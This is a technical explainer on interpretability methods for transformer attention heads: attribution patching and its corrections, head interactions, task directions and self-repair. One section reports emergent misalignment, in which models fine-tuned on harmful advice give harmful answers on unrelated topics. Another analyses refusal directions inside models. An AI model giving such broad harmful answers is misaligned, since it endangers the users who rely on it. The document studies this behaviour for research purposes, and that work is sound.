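m(β) ≈ m + Σ_h β_h T_h + ½ Σ_h β_h² H_hh + Σ_{h<k} β_h β_k H_hk

H_hk is the second derivative of the margin with respect to the gains of heads h and k. The terms H_hh describe how a head's effect curves as its gain changes. The interaction terms, where h ≠ k, measure how much changing one head's gain alters the margin's slope with respect to another's. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of distinct heads.

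Heads in series interact even without any nonlinearity. If a later head copies what an earlier one wrote, and this adds c logits to the margin, the margin contains the term c(1 + β_h)(1 + β_k). Both slopes are c, and so is H_hk. Removing either head lowers the margin by c, and removing both also lowers it by only c, because the first removal already eliminates the term. The frozen, MLP-free model above is therefore linear in each gain separately but not in all of them together.

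The neuron example shows a weakness of the expansion. Near x = 1.4 the neuron is a straight line, so every second derivative is zero and the expansion still predicts a loss of 7. For removal, it is safer to measure the interaction directly, by taking the loss from removing both heads and subtracting the losses from removing each one alone. Here that is 2 − 4 = −2. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proved the general version for replacing a set of components with their outputs on another prompt: the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more components. For the twelve heads of one layer, there are 4,083 interactions.

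Interactions can also be positive. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(1 − x) and writes 2 units *against* the right answer per unit of activation, and each of two heads supplies x = 1. Either head alone keeps the activation at zero, so removing one has no effect, while removing both shifts the output 2 units away from the right answer. Both slopes are also zero, so an analyst who tested the heads one at a time, by removal or by slope, would discard them both.

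Interactions of both signs occur in GPT-2 small on the missing-name task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each head that steers attention away from the repeated name with each earlier head that helps to detect the repetition. All 36 pairs had negative interactions, as expected for heads in series, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503 logits. The name-moving heads and their backups behave more like the two heads that keep a neuron silent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that removing eleven of them together lowered the margin by 1.30, although their separate effects added up to only 0.67. The effects of removing a random set of eleven heads were roughly additive.

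Heads interact with MLPs too. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) removed a head and an MLP from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, separately and together. The interaction was 12% as large as the two single effects combined on one prompt and 33% as large on another.

The effect of changing even a single head depends on the other components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on the original prompt and replaced the output of head 9 in layer 9 with its output on a prompt that had three different names. The margin fell by 0.29. They then ran the altered prompt and inserted the head's original output, which raised the margin by 2.58. Both experiments swapped the same two vectors, but the effect was almost nine times as large when the rest of the model was processing the altered prompt. They proved that this kind of interaction is the product of how far the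 head's output moves, how far everything that bypasses the head moves, and the average curvature of the later layers between the runs.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Researchers were computing total slopes before they used them to explain models. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wanted to know which heads they could delete to make a model smaller and faster. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable ξ_h, which is the gain 1 + β under another name, and defined the head's importance as

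I_h = average over inputs of |∂L/∂ξ_h| = average of |o_h · ∂L/∂o_h|

where L is the training loss. Apart from the absolute value, this is the total slope with the loss in place of the margin. The absolute value keeps inputs with opposite signs from cancelling.

Deleting heads in order of increasing importance, as estimated from slopes, removed 20% of the heads of an English–French translation model and 40% of those of BERT, an early language model from Google, with no noticeable loss. Ranking the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone gave worse results. This may only reflect that single effects are a poor guide to deleting dozens of heads at once, so it doesn't show that slopes predict single removals well.

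*Attribution patching*, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, applies the same idea to replacing a head's output with its output o′_h on another prompt:

estimated change in m = (o′_h − o_h) · g_h

Attribution patching needs a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass to estimate the effects of all heads. Actually running the replacements would take a forward pass per head. Setting o′_h to zero gives −T_h, so for the neuron above, attribution patching estimates the effect of removal as −7. Freezing every later layer and ρ makes the gradient g_h equal to w/ρ, so attribution scores are the special case in which nothing downstream responds to the change.

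The estimates match real replacements better in some models than in others. For one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two.

### The corrections in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues studied why attribution patching misses important components and proposed a corrected version, AtP*. One correction, for saturated attention, recomputes the softmax exactly when the patch changes a query or a key, and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. In the example with "Mary", this gives the true fall in attention weight, 0.79 instead of 0.06. The extra computation for all queries and keys together is less than two forward passes. For MLPs, they similarly suggest estimating the neuron's input linearly and then applying the nonlinear function exactly. For the ReLU neuron, this gives the correct effect of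 removal, 2.

The other correction deals with cancellation. Suppose a head's direct effect is +2 and its effect through later layers is −1.9, perhaps because of erasure, in which a later component writes in the opposite direction to the head. The total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by only 5%, the estimated total is 0.005, and the head is overlooked.

GradDrop addresses this cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which removes every path through that layer, and then averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If one layer causes the cancellation, blocking that layer reveals the head's effect. The method takes one backward pass per layer, and its result can rank components but doesn't predict the signed effect. The benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific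 to a prompt.

AtP* leaves open whether to freeze the normalization scales or to linearize them, as backpropagation normally does. Kramár and colleagues compared both options in a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. Freezing is exact if the new vector is as long as the old one, and usually better if the vectors are more than 60 degrees apart. It is mostly worse for small changes. They therefore expect freezing to help with replacing a whole stream vector, but not with replacing a single head's output. They did not test this on a trained model.

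The first head from the normalization example, whose output is 40% as long as the stream, falls in between. For doubling, the linearized prediction is off by 0.20 logits and the frozen one by 0.80. For removal, the errors are nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.29.

### Following the curve

One can also correct for curvature in general instead of recomputing particular functions. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add the second-order term of the expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the component's output and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's score with respect to that output. A second backward pass gives this term without computing all of H. For larger changes, they divide δ into K steps and recompute the gradient and the correction at each step.

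They also found that the curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network. For individual neurons, the curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for only the neuron's own curvature gave worse estimates than not correcting at all. The ReLU neuron is therefore a simplification here too, because all of its nonlinearity is in one known place.

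Taking steps works on the ReLU neuron, even though the neuron breaks the smoothness assumption behind Zhang and Wang's error bounds. The slope with respect to the gain is 7 above the threshold at 0.71 and 0 below it. Its average from a gain of 1 down to 0 is 7 × 0.286 = 2, which is the true effect of removal. The next table gives the effect of removal under each method.

| Method | Predicted cost of removal |
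|---|---|
| Attribution score | 0 |
| Total slope, or attribution patching | 7 |
| Total slope plus one second-order term | 7 |
| Five steps | 2.8 |
| Ten steps | 2.1 |
| Linear input, exact ReLU | 2 |
| Actual cost | 2 |

The single second-order term doesn't help because the neuron has no curvature at the starting point. Averaging along a separate path for each head takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang put ten-step averaging at about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a variant that needs less compute. It moves the input embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other and averages the gradients along the way, so each pass can be used for all components. But this variant no longer follows the change in any one head, because everything in the model changes together.

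None of these single-head estimates includes the interactions. Zhang and Wang's correction uses only each component's own curvature, because the number of computations needed to measure the cross terms grows with the square of the number of components.

### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Some methods deliberately freeze the attention patterns, because this makes the route through values linear and the contributions easy to add. Anthropic's attribution graphs do this to trace how *features*, directions in the model's internal vectors that stand for recognizable concepts, influence one another and the output. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains what freezing the patterns leaves out. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly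 shows information flowing from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output, but not why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

A component that only changes queries or keys acts entirely through the attention weights. If the analyst holds the weights constant, its measured effect is exactly zero, even if the answer depends heavily on it. Attribution scores likewise assign credit to the head that copies the name but none to the heads that determine where it attends. The total slope includes these effects because backpropagation runs through the softmax, but only to first order.

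Kamath and colleagues fill the gap by decomposing the attention scores themselves. Before the softmax, an attention score is linear in the stream vector on the query side and linear in the one on the key side. If each stream vector is a sum of components, the attention score is a sum over pairs:

s_j = Σ_a Σ_b c_aᵀ W_QK c_b

Here c_a runs over the components at the query position, c_b runs over those at the key position, and W_QK combines the query and key matrices with the constant 1/√d_k. With normalization, the scales have to be frozen here too. The components in this case are features, but head outputs would work the same way.

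In the "Aunt Sally" example, one of the large terms pairs a query-side feature with a key-side feature for names of aunts and uncles. Removing the key-side feature from the inputs of the relevant heads made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic aunts' names. The feature had to be removed from between 3% and 10% of all heads. With the attention patterns of the other heads frozen, fewer than half as many were enough, apparently because later heads otherwise started attending to "Sally" themselves. Freezing the patterns therefore also hides one way a model compensates for a missing head.

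The pairwise sum explains an attention score but not the attention weight. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a term that raises every position's score equally changes no weight, and a head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can see such negative terms but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. Other methods still leave the attention patterns unexplained. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, treats the attention weights as constants and lists this as a limitation.

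The omitted effect can be large enough to change a model's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one, only in the query inputs of a few heads that check whether two properties match. The heads shifted their attention, and the answer changed to "No". A calculation with frozen attention patterns would have given a predicted change of zero.

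## Reading head contributions in trained models: which direction and which heads

Attribution scores show which components contribute directly to a model's answer, but they omit the effects a head has through later layers. The scores also depend on the direction used. The same head can rank near the top along one direction and score zero along another, so a list of important heads can mislead if the direction is poorly chosen.

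The direction is easy to choose for the missing-name task, because there are two candidate names and the difference between their unembedding vectors separates them. Many tasks have more than two possible answers, and some behaviours, such as refusing a request, have no fixed answer token.

### The right label against several wrong ones

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, looked for the heads that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct uses to classify the sentiment of Indonesian sentences. They wanted to fine-tune only those heads on related languages with little training data, such as Javanese and Buginese. With three labels (positive, neutral and negative), no single pair of tokens defines the margin. Their task direction subtracts the average of the wrong labels from the right one:

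w = u_c − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{y≠c} u_y

Here c is the right label and K is the number of labels. Because the dot product is linear, projecting onto w gives the right label's average margin over the wrong labels, so a head's effects on different margins can cancel. For example, a head that adds 1 logit to the margin over "neutral" and subtracts 1 logit from the margin over "negative" scores zero, but it could still determine the answer on a sentence where "negative" is the only wrong label with a logit close to the right label's.

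Their score for a head, which they call task-directional relevance, is

R_h = (δ_h · w) / |w|

where δ_h is the part of the head's output that is specific to the input: the output minus its average over a set with equal numbers of examples for each label. (For heads in earlier layers, the method first carries this vector forward through the layers in between by fixed rules.) With the average subtracted, δ_h · w / ρ predicts the cost of mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

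Contextual decomposition ranks heads by the size of the input-specific part of their output divided by the size of the average part. This ratio ignores sign, so a head that writes strongly towards a wrong label can rank as high as one that writes equally strongly towards the right label. Projecting each head's output onto w gives a signed score that distinguishes the two.

Nur'aini and colleagues selected about 63 of the model's 512 heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages reduced the model's accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, compared with 14% for the same number of random heads outside the selection and 4% for heads with negative scores. In the larger Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, however, removing the negative-scoring heads reduced accuracy by 31%, so a model's accuracy can depend on heads that write against the right label.

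### How many heads write one answer

Gao and Gao studied a task with only two labels, so the task direction is the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors, with the learned gain folded in. Each prompt lists twelve sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, such as "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints, and ends with a new sentence to label. Nothing in training connects "bar" with complaints, so the model has to learn the connection from the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

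Copying activations between matched prompts revealed how Qwen3-4B uses labeled examples in its prompt to classify a new sentence. Heads in the middle layers write each example sentence's class into the residual stream at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers attend to the labels of sentences in the same class as the new one and copy those labels. "Copier" heads in the last six layers convert the readers' output into logits, and about two dozen "brake" heads lower the logit of whichever label came last.

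They also decomposed the margin along w, on both the original prompts and matched prompts where the other label was correct. The next table gives the main contributions in logits.

| Component | Margin on the original prompt | Change when the other label becomes right |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 |
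| Whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 |

The change in margin between prompts is more informative than the margin on one prompt, because anything a component adds regardless of the prompt cancels out. In Qwen3-4B, 14 of the 1,152 heads carried half of the change and 46 carried 80%. In SmolLM3-3B, which has half as many heads, 8 carried half and 45 carried 80%. No head in Qwen3-4B wrote more than 0.2 logits, so a margin of 1.3 logits needs at least seven heads. Gao and Gao attributed the spread to this limit on what each head can write, but amplifying a few reader heads did not make up for the loss of the others.

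Counts like these depend on how much the heads cancel one another. If three heads contribute +1, +1 and −1, the total is 1, which equals the contribution of a single positive head. A model with large negative contributions can therefore seem to rely on fewer heads than it does.

The readers' contributions in the table are also small. In a separate test, Gao and Gao reproduced about 60% of the change in the margin by copying the outputs of just twenty readers from a matched prompt into the original run. Along w, all the attention in the reader layers accounts for only 27% (0.36 of 1.33). The readers look up the label, but later components write most of it into the logits, and the decomposition attributes each contribution to the component that wrote it last.

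### Raising every label or choosing one

A single label's logit is a poor guide here too, because a head may raise it just by raising the logits of all the labels. In the prompts with "foo" and "bar", such a head helps the model answer with a label instead of some other word, but doesn't help it pick the right label.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, proposed separate scores for the two jobs, under the name Task Subspace Logit Attribution. Put the unembedding vectors of the labels side by side as the columns of a matrix U. The matrix

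P = U (UᵀU)⁻¹ Uᵀ

then projects any vector onto the subspace that the labels span. The two scores are

recognition score = |P o_h|

choice score = (w · o_h) / |P o_h|

where w is the right label's unembedding minus the average of the wrong ones, as in the sentiment study. The recognition score measures how much the head writes into the label subspace. Since w lies in that subspace, the choice score equals |w| times the cosine of the angle between w and the projected output, so it measures whether the head points towards the right label once everything outside the subspace is gone.

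An example with two labels makes the scores easier to compare. Suppose the two unembedding vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and ignore normalization.

| Head | Right label | Wrong label | Margin | Recognition score | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +3 | 0 | 4.24 | 0 |
| B | +1 | −1 | +2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| D | −3 | −3 | 0 | 4.24 | 0 |

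Ranking by the right label's logit puts head A first and head B second, although head A adds nothing to the margin. Yang and colleagues found this confusion in Llama-3-8B, using seven classification datasets and prompts with eight examples. The heads that ranked highest along the right label's direction overlapped heavily with the recognition heads. Removing the heads responsible for choosing the right label should leave the model picking labels at random, but removing these top-ranked heads did not.

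The paper's own recognition and choice scores separated the two jobs better. Removing the top 3% of heads by recognition score cut the proportion of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% by choice score lowered accuracy by about 30%, while the proportion of valid labels fell by only about 10%. Recognition heads also attended more to the labels in the examples, while choice heads attended more to the sentence the model had to classify.

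Using a subspace also makes the result less dependent on the exact label words. The labels "favourable" and "unfavourable" describe the same task as "positive" and "negative", and the unembedding vectors of related words lie partly in a common subspace. Yang and colleagues selected recognition heads on prompts that used "positive" and "negative", then removed those heads on prompts that used "favourable" and "unfavourable". In five of six models, this did more damage than removing the heads with the largest summed logits for the original labels.

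The table also shows weaknesses in both scores. Head D pushes both labels down, which is the opposite of recognizing them, but it gets the same recognition score as head A because a length has no sign. Choosing between the labels raises head B's recognition score, because the difference between the labels also lies in the label subspace. Head C has the same choice score as head B although it writes a tenth as much, so a high choice score alone doesn't mean that a head contributes much to the answer. Neither score is additive across heads, but the numerator of the choice score is. That numerator is the ordinary attribution score along w, except that it omits the learned gain and the division by ρ.

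### Directions inside the network

For a behaviour without a fixed answer token, researchers usually build the direction from examples. They run the model on prompts that produce the behaviour and on similar prompts that don't, average the stream vectors of each group at some layer ℓ, and subtract:

d = mean of h_ℓ (behaviour) − mean of h_ℓ (control)

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used such difference-of-means directions to study whether models refuse in the same way when they lack knowledge as when a request is unsafe. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. For example, one prompt asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, and its control asks for the Library of Congress's number. Another asks for the number of a named private individual, and its control asks for the number of a building's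 management office.

They scored each head by how much more it writes along a refusal direction on refused prompts than on their controls:

score_h = average over pairs of ( o_h(refused) − o_h(control) ) · d̂

where d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. When d̂ comes from the plain difference d at layer ℓ, the scores of the embedding and of every head and MLP up to that layer add up to d · d̂ = |d|. This sum is exact without freezing anything, because the stream at layer ℓ is the sum of what the components have written so far, and the projection comes before any normalization.

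The exact total is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the direction and the scores come from the same data, the total is positive for any two groups of prompts, even groups chosen at random. With random groups, some heads will still have the largest scores, even though the direction means nothing. Testing the scores on new prompts, or comparing them with scores from shuffled groups, guards against this.

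A projection at layer ℓ also has no fixed relation to the output. Let g be the gradient of some output, such as a margin, with respect to the stream at that layer. For a small head output o,

change in output ≈ g · o = (g · d̂)(d̂ · o) + g · o⊥

where o⊥ is the part of o perpendicular to d̂. The projection d̂ · o affects the output only after multiplication by g · d̂, which measures how strongly the later layers respond to the direction. If they ignore it, g · d̂ is zero, and a head with a large projection has no effect by this route. It may still have a large effect through o⊥, which the projection leaves out. For an output direction at the final layer, with normalization frozen, g is w/ρ and the second term disappears. That is why scores there come in logits, while scores at an intermediate layer are lengths in the stream.

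One way to test a direction is to add it to the residual stream and observe the model's behaviour. When Son and colleagues did this on prompts that the models normally answer, refusals rose strongly in their version of Llama-3-8B but only a little in their version of Gemma-2-9B. So the same kind of direction, built from the same prompts, can affect the later layers of one model much more than those of another.

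The two kinds of refusal shared much of their direction. In six models, the cosine between their directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. Most heads scored near zero for both kinds. Heads with larger scores tended to score high for both, though a smaller group scored high for only one. In the fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, the heads that wrote most along the shared direction were in the last fifth of the network, but in Gemma they were spread between about 12% and 60% of its depth. Late MLPs also contributed to the part of the direction specific to missing knowledge. Son and colleagues describe the head results as evidence about the projection, not as a complete circuit for refusal.

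A head above layer ℓ writes to the stream only after ℓ, so it has no term in the sum. One can still project its output onto d̂, but the result only measures how much that output resembles a direction taken from an earlier layer.

### What the average of a head leaves unclear

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, studied reflection in reasoning models, which often interrupt a chain of reasoning with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check". They split the model's reasoning into steps, identified the reflective steps by such keywords, and took the difference of means between reflective and other steps at the first token of each step. They computed a separate direction from each attention layer's output, whereas the refusal directions came from the whole residual stream.

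In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers of 12 heads, they then projected each head's average output onto the direction for its layer:

score_h = (average of o_h) · d_l

The largest projections were in the last layer. Few heads had positive projections, and most of those were in deeper layers. Yan and colleagues suggest that these heads may control reflection directly.

The formula doesn't support that conclusion by itself, because it uses the head's average output instead of the difference between its outputs on reflective steps and other steps. A head that writes 5 units along d_l on every step scores 5 but has no influence on which steps are reflective. A head that writes +1 on reflective steps and −1 on the others would average near zero if the two kinds were equally common, even though its output separates them perfectly. The score for refusal avoids this problem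 by first subtracting the head's output on the control prompt.

The difference of means may also partly represent a keyword rather than reflection, for example if nearly all the reflective steps begin with "Wait". Yan and colleagues attribute the large projections in the last layer to that layer's role in producing such keywords.

The evidence is better for the directions than for the heads. Subtracting the directions at the start of each step made a 14-billion-parameter model reflect less. The model used 43% fewer tokens on a set of school mathematics problems, with almost no change in accuracy (95.07% compared with 95.15%). But this intervention changed the output of whole attention and MLP layers, so it does not show which heads matter.

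### Projection and cosine similarity

Some studies score heads by cosine similarity instead of projection. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this for emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. For each copy, they computed the average difference v between the stream vectors of misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts.

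To score a head, they ran the original model, replaced that one head's output with its output in the fine-tuned copy, and measured the stream h at layer 23 before and after:

score_h = cos(h_after, v) − cos(h_before, v), where cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

This score requires an intervention. Because the model recomputes the layers between the head and layer 23, the score includes the head's indirect effects up to layer 23. Unlike a projection, it is also divided by the length of the stream.

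Suppose the stream has length 10 and a projection of 5 onto v̂ (v scaled to length 1), so its cosine with v is 0.5. One head adds a vector of length 5 in the same direction as the stream, which raises the projection by 2.5 but leaves the cosine at 0.5. Another head cancels 3 units of the part of the stream perpendicular to v. Its own projection is zero, but it shortens the stream to 7.55, so the cosine rises to 0.66. The first head therefore ranks higher by projection but lower by cosine.

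The change in cosine has an advantage for studying how a head affects later layers. Ignoring the learned gain, the next layer's input after RMSNorm has component √d · cos(h, v) along v̂, where d is the width of the stream. The change in cosine therefore measures how much the head changed the next layers' input along that direction. However, the heads' scores don't sum to the total change, for the same reason that rescaling a head has a nonlinear effect through the final normalization.

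Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three copies, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. Inserting a copy's top five heads together into the original model closed 22% of the gap in cosine for the medical copy, 48% for the financial one and 52% for the sports one. Haseeb and Tahir warn that v may also encode differences in the content or style of the answers. All the answers came from the medical copy, so v could include traits specific to that model. The scores alone don't show whether it does, but replacing the selected heads in the fine-tuned copies with their original versions made harmful answers less frequent.

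### When the MLPs write most of the answer

A ranking of heads covers only part of the sum. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the task was to answer a question without using a forbidden word, for example to name the capital of France without writing "Paris". The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, often wrote the word anyway. On prompts where it would have given the forbidden word with a probability of at least 80% without the instruction, the last layer's contributions to that word's logit were as follows:

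| Last layer | Model used the word | Model avoided it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | +12.4 | +9.7 | 2.7 |
| Attention | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0.4 |

The MLP accounts for 87% of the layer's difference between failures and successes, so scoring only this layer's heads would miss most of it. The attention patterns showed even less of the difference. Where the answer begins, the heads' attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was almost the same whether the model went on to use the word (0.011 of the total) or not (0.012).

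These contributions are to the forbidden word's logit alone, so they don't show how far the MLP also raises the alternatives.

The MLPs dominate even more clearly in a mathematical task. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers on elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. The models had to distinguish curves of rank 0, which have finitely many rational solutions, from curves of rank 1, which have infinitely many. The input for each curve was 128 numbers, obtained largely by counting the curve's solutions modulo primes. Each model has two layers with four heads each, and reads its answer from a special token that initially carries no information about the curve.

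The second-layer MLP's average absolute contribution along the difference between the two output directions was 7.5 times that of an individual head. All eight heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the output. The model still needs the heads despite their small direct contribution, because only attention can bring information about the curve to the special token. Without the heads, the MLPs there would receive the same input for every curve, so they could not tell the curves apart.

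The net contribution of the MLPs can be just as misleading. In the table for Qwen3-4B's labelling task, the late MLPs' net contribution slightly opposes the change in the answer. But Gao and Gao traced the readers' output and found that about 40% of its effect passed through those same MLPs. The MLPs' other contributions must have outweighed the effect they passed on.

### Large contributions that distinguish nothing

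Konda also tested whether the neurons most strongly connected to the output are the ones that separate the two classes of curve. Each neuron in the second MLP writes a fixed vector. Projecting that vector onto the output direction gives the neuron's readout weight, the amount it adds to the output per unit of activation. In a representative model, the ten neurons with the largest absolute readout weights all ranked outside the top 100 of 512 for how well their activations separated the classes.

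The top five neurons by readout weight were useless for telling rank-0 curves from rank-1 curves. Konda measured the probability that the neurons' combined contribution is higher for a random rank-0 curve than for a random rank-1 curve, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.50 to 0.51 for the top five neurons and 0.956 for the top 20. A classifier trained on the 20 neurons that best separated the classes reached 0.992.

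A readout weight describes how a neuron would affect the output if it became active. A neuron with a large weight still adds the same amount to every output if its activation is the same on every curve. Similarly, a head can have a high average attribution score because it adds 2 logits to the margin for "foo" over "bar" on every prompt. Such a head contributes to a general preference for "foo" but doesn't help the model tell complaints from compliments. Comparing the head's scores between matched prompts shows whether its contribution changes with the type of prompt.

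The opposite mistake is to dismiss components that matter. The 20 neurons that best separated the curves contributed, on average, 9.71 towards "rank 0" when the curve had rank 0 and 1.19 in the same direction when it had rank 1. As a group, they never push towards "rank 1". The model gives that answer when the usual push towards "rank 0" is missing. Someone who decomposed only the output for a rank-1 curve would see these neurons pushing weakly towards the wrong answer and might dismiss them, although their combined contribution differs by 8.5 between the two kinds of curve.

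## Removing one head: predicted and measured effects

The simplest test of a head's attribution score is to remove the head and see whether the margin falls by that score. In the missing-name task, it fell by far less. Wang and colleagues found that three heads in GPT-2 small directly raise the margin more than any others: L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (the layer's number, then the head's, both counted from 0). They called these heads name movers because they attend strongly to the missing name and copy it to the output. When they removed all three at once, the average margin of 3.56 logits fell by only about 0.2, or 5%.

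*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how other heads compensated when the name movers were removed. The removal lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined direct contribution of eight other heads rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight heads at their original outputs during the removal lowered the margin by a further 0.57 logits. This is about half of their gain, presumably because other components made up for part of this loss too.

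### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues had identified the same eight heads by remeasuring every head's direct effect after the removal. They called these heads backup name movers. Four behave much like the name movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour the repeated name. The removal also affected two "negative name movers", L10H7 and L11H10, which normally lower the margin. Afterwards, L11H10 lowered it less and L10H7 raised it.

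Vaidyanathan and colleagues later checked which heads matter more once the name movers are gone. They replaced each head's output with the output it produces on a sentence containing three different names, first with the name movers intact and then without them. The table gives the resulting loss in margin for the three heads that changed most. A negative number means the margin rose.

| Head | Role | Name movers intact | Name movers removed |
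|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | Backup | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |

The largest change came from a head that stopped opposing the answer. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10) changed by no more than 0.02. L9H0 could not have responded, because it is in the same layer as two of the name movers and below the third, so it never receives their output.

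Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without it.

### Measuring self-repair on ordinary text

A single sentence pattern in a single small model might be a special case, and McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers rather than heads. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed individual heads while models read ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the part of the predicted change that fails to appear:

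self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

The logit here is the correct next token's logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. The task direction is therefore the correct token's unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector. The head's direct effect is its attribution score along that direction.

If a head scores 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.8 instead, self-repair is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components perform worse without the head, and they leave it out of their analysis.

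Resample ablation replaces a head's output with one taken from unrelated text. The replacement usually has almost no direct effect on the logit of the token in question, so the predicted change in that logit is roughly minus the head's score. When each head in Pythia-1B was ablated separately over a million tokens of The Pile, the Pythia models' training data, many ablations lowered the logit by less than the head's score. This happened even in the last layer, where only the final normalization can compensate. Results were similar in Pythia-410M, GPT-2 medium and Llama-7B.

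Most heads write strongly towards the right token only occasionally, so Rushing and Nanda studied each head on the 2% of tokens where its score was highest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on these tokens, but it was rarely complete, and the amount varied widely between heads in the same layer.

The effect of removing a head also varies widely between tokens. In Pythia-410M, the removal of L22H11 or L20H6 is partly repaired on average, but across 5,000 individual tokens the repair ranged from very little to more than the head's whole score. When the repair exceeded the score, removing a helpful head *raised* the logit of the right token. For L23H1 and L20H14, there was no clear relationship between the score and the measured change. This is unsurprising for L23H1, which seldom writes anything along the direction, but L20H14 has substantial scores.

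Some of this scatter may come from resample ablation itself, which gives noisy results unless one averages over several replacements.

### Normalization and a few neurons

Rushing and Nanda split self-repair into three parts: changes in the direct effects of later heads, changes in those of later MLPs, and a remainder, which they attribute to the final normalization scale. They estimate that the remainder is about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over the top 2% of tokens in many layers of several models.

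They call that figure directional, and their calculation shows why. Dividing by the direct effect gives very large values on tokens where that effect is small, so they clipped every token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Suppose normalization makes up for more than the head's entire score on three of ten tokens and makes the loss slightly worse on the other seven. Clipping turns these into three values of 100% and seven of 0%, which average 30%, although normalization didn't repair 30% of the effect on any token.

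The direction of the effect is much clearer. Rushing and Nanda compared the normalization scale before and after removing head L11H2 in Pythia-160M, using the head's top 2% of tokens. Removal reduced the scale, and so amplified the remaining margin, on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. That order makes sense because a resampled output is a full-sized vector that sometimes makes the residual stream longer.

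For another head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation raised the correct token's logit on some tokens where the head's score was positive. Only the final normalization comes after that head, so the increase must have come from a change in its scale. Some heads are less sensitive to the type of ablation. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, all three types changed the scale by similar amounts.

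Individual neurons in the last MLP also compensate for a removed head. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the right answer and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the answer loses only 0.3 logits. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. When they removed head L30H8 from Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the head's top tokens.

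The last MLP of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, so the largest change among them would seem large even if all the changes were noise. The unmodified run provides better evidence. In most of the models tested, the neurons that compensated most were already lowering the correct token's logit before the head was removed, as anti-erasure requires. In Llama-7B, this held on average only for the top compensating neuron.

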